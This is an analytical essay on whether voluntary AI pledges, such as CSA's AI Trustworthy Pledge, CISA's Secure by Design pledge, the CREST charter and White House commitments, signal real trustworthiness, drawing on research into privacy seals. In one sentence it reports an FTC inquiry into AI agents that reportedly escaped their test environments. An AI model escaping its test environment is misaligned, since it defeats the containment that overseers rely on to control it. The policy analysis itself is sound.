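The trade press didn't test these arguments much. Knowles (2025), in *Cloud Security Alliance launches pledge for responsible AI use*, summarized the four principles, listed the launch signatories and quoted CSA's chief executive, but no outside expert. She also wrote that signatories "are required to ensure" that their systems follow the guidelines, which makes a promise sound like an enforced rule.

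### What a free badge can signal

Suppose 100 companies sell AI software. Sixty are careful and 40 are careless, and buyers can't tell which are which. Signing a pledge takes $500 of staff time and gives a company a badge that brings in $50,000 a year in extra sales. Every company comes out ahead by signing, so all 100 sign. A buyer who sees the badge still faces a 40% chance of a careless supplier.

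Now suppose the badge requires an audit. A careful company already has the records an auditor wants, so the audit costs it $20,000. A careless company has to create the records and fix the problems they reveal, which costs $90,000. Careful companies still gain from the badge, but careless ones would lose $40,000, so only the careful ones apply. A badge separates the two groups only if it costs careless companies more than it is worth to them and costs careful companies less.

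A badge can be useful without perfectly separating trustworthy companies from untrustworthy ones. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, used Bayes' rule to show that a certificate should raise a buyer's confidence whenever trustworthy companies are more likely to get it than untrustworthy ones. In a group of 100 companies, 60 of them careful, if all the careful companies sign but only 20 of the careless ones do, 75% of the badges belong to careful companies. If 30 careful companies and all 40 careless ones sign, the figure is 43%, below the 60% for the whole group, so the badge should lower a buyer's confidence somewhat.

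The pledge's badge could be a good or a bad sign about a company's AI governance. Companies with staff working on AI governance are more likely to hear about the pledge, but companies with weak records have more to gain from the free reassurance it offers. Nobody can tell from the signatories' logos which effect is larger.

### When breaking the promise is what costs money

CSA's defenders can reasonably argue that the badge could deter careless companies. Signing may take little effort, but a company that signs and is then caught misusing data looks worse than one that never promised anything.

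How well the pledge deters careless companies depends on their odds of getting caught. Suppose the badge is worth $50,000 to a company, and a publicly exposed breach of the pledge would cost it an extra $1 million in lost customers and legal trouble. If a careless company has a 10% chance of exposure each year, the expected cost of signing is $100,000, so it should not sign. At 2%, the expected cost is $20,000, so it should. CSA does little to raise those odds, since its published procedure includes no checks and no route for complaints. The pledge's wording also gives an accused company plenty of room to argue that it complied.

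A company that breaks a pledge could face legal consequences in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. In *A view from DC*, an October 2026 opinion column for an association of privacy professionals, Zweifel-Keegan argued that the FTC can enforce voluntary commitments such as those that leading AI developers had just made at the White House. The agency confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). That inquiry reportedly centers on AI agents that escaped their test environments and on the handling of consumer data, so it may never settle how far a general pledge binds a company.

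A specific promise is much easier for a regulator to act on. If Andesite trained its AI on customers' data after announcing that it doesn't, the announcement would be plainly false. It would be far harder to prove that a signatory had failed to "foster transparency." Companies that make specific promises therefore bear most of the legal risk. A cautious lawyer might well approve the pledge but delete the sentence about training data, even though that is the sentence customers can use.

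The confirmation of "alignment" may carry more legal risk than the promises do, because it describes a company's current practice.

Edelman recounts a case in which legal action did expose a broken promise. Gratis Internet, which offered users free gifts, promised in its privacy policy not to sell their personal details. After complaints in 2004, TRUSTe, which awarded privacy seals to websites, investigated Gratis and cleared it. New York's attorney general later went to court and uncovered the sale of 7.2 million users' names, addresses and phone numbers. The policy was specific enough to be proved false, but proving it took a prosecutor with legal powers.

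### Online privacy seals

Privacy seals are the closest well-studied parallel to CSA's badge. Websites displayed them to reassure visitors, and in 1999 the FTC endorsed them as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation. Edelman asked whether sites with a seal were safer.

Edelman compared the seal programs' member lists with ratings of about 529,000 of the web's most popular sites from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites automatically. The software gave each web form its own email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

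| Sites | Number | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Most sites with a TRUSTe seal were trustworthy, but sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail a test.

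BBBOnLine, the Better Business Bureau's program, did better. It required applicants to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, whereas TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' descriptions of themselves. Only three of BBBOnLine's sites were bad, so its advantage over ordinary sites could be luck. It also stayed small, had a backlog of applicants, and eventually closed to new ones.

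TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of these findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to change something first. That may well be true, and CSA asks less of its signatories. But a site could fix its paperwork and still treat people badly. One certified site, Maxmoolah.com, had a privacy policy that allowed it to share email addresses, and a tester who gave it a single address received 485 messages in a week.

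TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year for its seal, but a fee does little to distinguish careful sites from careless ones when both pay the same amount.

The seals seem to have become less reliable over time. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 was untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 on its list in January 2006. He had to judge the early members by their later behavior, so the trend is approximate. He attributes it to less reputable companies joining to benefit from the good name that the program's reputable founders had given the seal. CSA's pledge also began with well-known companies, such as Okta and Zscaler, and a buyer can't assume that later signatories resemble them.

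The comparison has limits. TRUSTe's seal was for consumers, who rarely investigate a website before typing in an email address. CSA's signatories sell mostly to businesses, many of which send suppliers long questionnaires, so a badge is less likely to be the deciding factor. SiteAdvisor also tested for spam and spyware, which TRUSTe's rules didn't cover. The study shows which companies sought the seal, but not how it affected them. Still, it is a reason for caution about badges that rely on applicants' own word, and CSA's relies on it more completely than TRUSTe's did.

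### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities and to report publicly on what the models could do. Wang, Huang and colleagues checked what all 16 had disclosed in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in October 2025.

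The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 54%, according to the abstract of the published paper, though its results section has 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The results section gives 22.9%, but the individual scores in the paper fit 17%.)

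Companies most readily disclosed information that helped them sell their products. All 16 described what their models could do, but only two, Google and Inflection, showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority or resources.

Scores like these measure what companies disclose, which is only indirect evidence of what they do. A company that guards its model weights well may score poorly because it has good reason to keep its methods private. High scores can also mislead. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and audio, often because they made no models that produce either. Meta's work with two child-protection groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also describe conduct from before 2025, and the industry has changed a lot since then.

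The study also cannot show what the commitments caused, because it has no scores from before the companies signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the commitments attracted companies that were already behaving well and may have changed little about how they behaved. That would count against Catteddu's idea that the pledge creates peer pressure, but lend some support to his idea that it works as a market signal.

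Vague wording was a problem even in AI companies' commitments to the White House, which were longer and more detailed than CSA's pledge. The companies had promised to reward people who reported flaws, but the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer that a program excluding many flaws in the models themselves "arguably complies" (*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, July 2024). Others told Transformer that the commitments were a good first step because they were faster than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. CSA can make a similar case for its pledge, but that case gets weaker once certification exists.

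Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suit each company's role and include evidence that the public can check. They found a promise to "advance privacy" exceptionally hard to score, and CSA's promise of the "highest standards of privacy" would be no easier to score.

### How four voluntary schemes compare

| Scheme | Measurable goals | Deadline | Reporting | Outside check |
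|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Trustworthy Pledge, 2025 | None | None | None | None |
| CISA Secure by Design pledge, 2024 | Seven goals, with suggested measures | One year from signing | Companies publish their progress | None; CISA planned an independent reviewer |
| CREST AI Charter, 2026 | Nine principles, no metrics | None | None | None; CREST wants standards that outsiders can assess |
| White House accord, 2026 | Four layers of control, no metrics | December 2026 and January 2027 | Auditors report to a board committee | An auditor that the company hires |

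The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) opened its *Secure by Design Pledge* to software companies in May 2024. Signatories promise a good-faith effort within a year toward seven goals, such as eliminating default passwords and getting more customers to use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Companies that make measurable progress should publish how they did it, and those that don't can explain their difficulties to CISA. The pledge is not legally binding, and CISA doesn't enforce it or verify that companies keep it.

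The goals of CISA's pledge were specific enough for companies to measure their progress. Okta, which later signed CSA's pledge as well, said after six months that it had met three of the seven goals. It also reported that 91% of its customers' administrators used multi-factor authentication and set a target of 100%, according to The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge*. Okta's security chief said the commitment had led the company to find exceptions in its default settings, which it planned to fix. Amazon's cloud division, however, said it was already "well aligned" on the day it signed CISA's pledge. The announcements about CSA's pledge don't report effects like those Okta described.

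Follow-through was limited across the whole group. CISA's Jack Cable said in The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that 248 companies had signed by the six-month mark and about 15 had published reports with concrete progress. The first 68 signatories reached their one-year deadline in May 2025. A month later, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed reports from ten companies, though others may have published reports that CISA hadn't added.

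Cable didn't want companies removed from the list for failing to report. He argued that if they stayed, customers could see that they had made a pledge and then published nothing. This is a sensible approach that would take little effort, and CSA could adopt it by asking each signatory for a page a year on what it has changed.

CREST, an industry body for cybersecurity companies, has a charter much closer to CSA's pledge. On 12 June 2026, Simpson (2026) announced its launch on CREST's behalf in *60+ cybersecurity organisations become founding signatories of the CREST AI Charter*, with about 60 founding signatories. Poireault (2026), in *New AI Security Charter Backed by Over 70 Cyber Firms*, reported 73 at the launch on 9 July.

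CREST's principles are more specific than CSA's. Under one of them, a company tells clients whether it may use their data to train models. A bank would want to know this before letting a firm like Cobalt test its systems. According to CREST, signatories agree to support the principles publicly, recognize them as a practical foundation and help shape trusted services, which falls short of promising to follow them. A company could do all of that and still not tell clients how it may use their data. CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, seems aware of this gap. He told Poireault it was "absolutely critical" to move quickly to standards that outsiders can assess.

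Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have internal controls on its most advanced models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee that receives the auditor's reports. The accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

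It originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in December. They are to hire the auditors and form the internal teams by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published deadlines also don't include one for making the auditors' findings public.

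Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, dismissed the accord and called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). The record of TRUSTe and of the 2023 commitments partly supports her view, but neither had an outside auditor for each company. The accord's weak point is more likely to be that the six AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors. Edelman blamed part of TRUSTe's leniency on its dependence on fees from the sites it certified.
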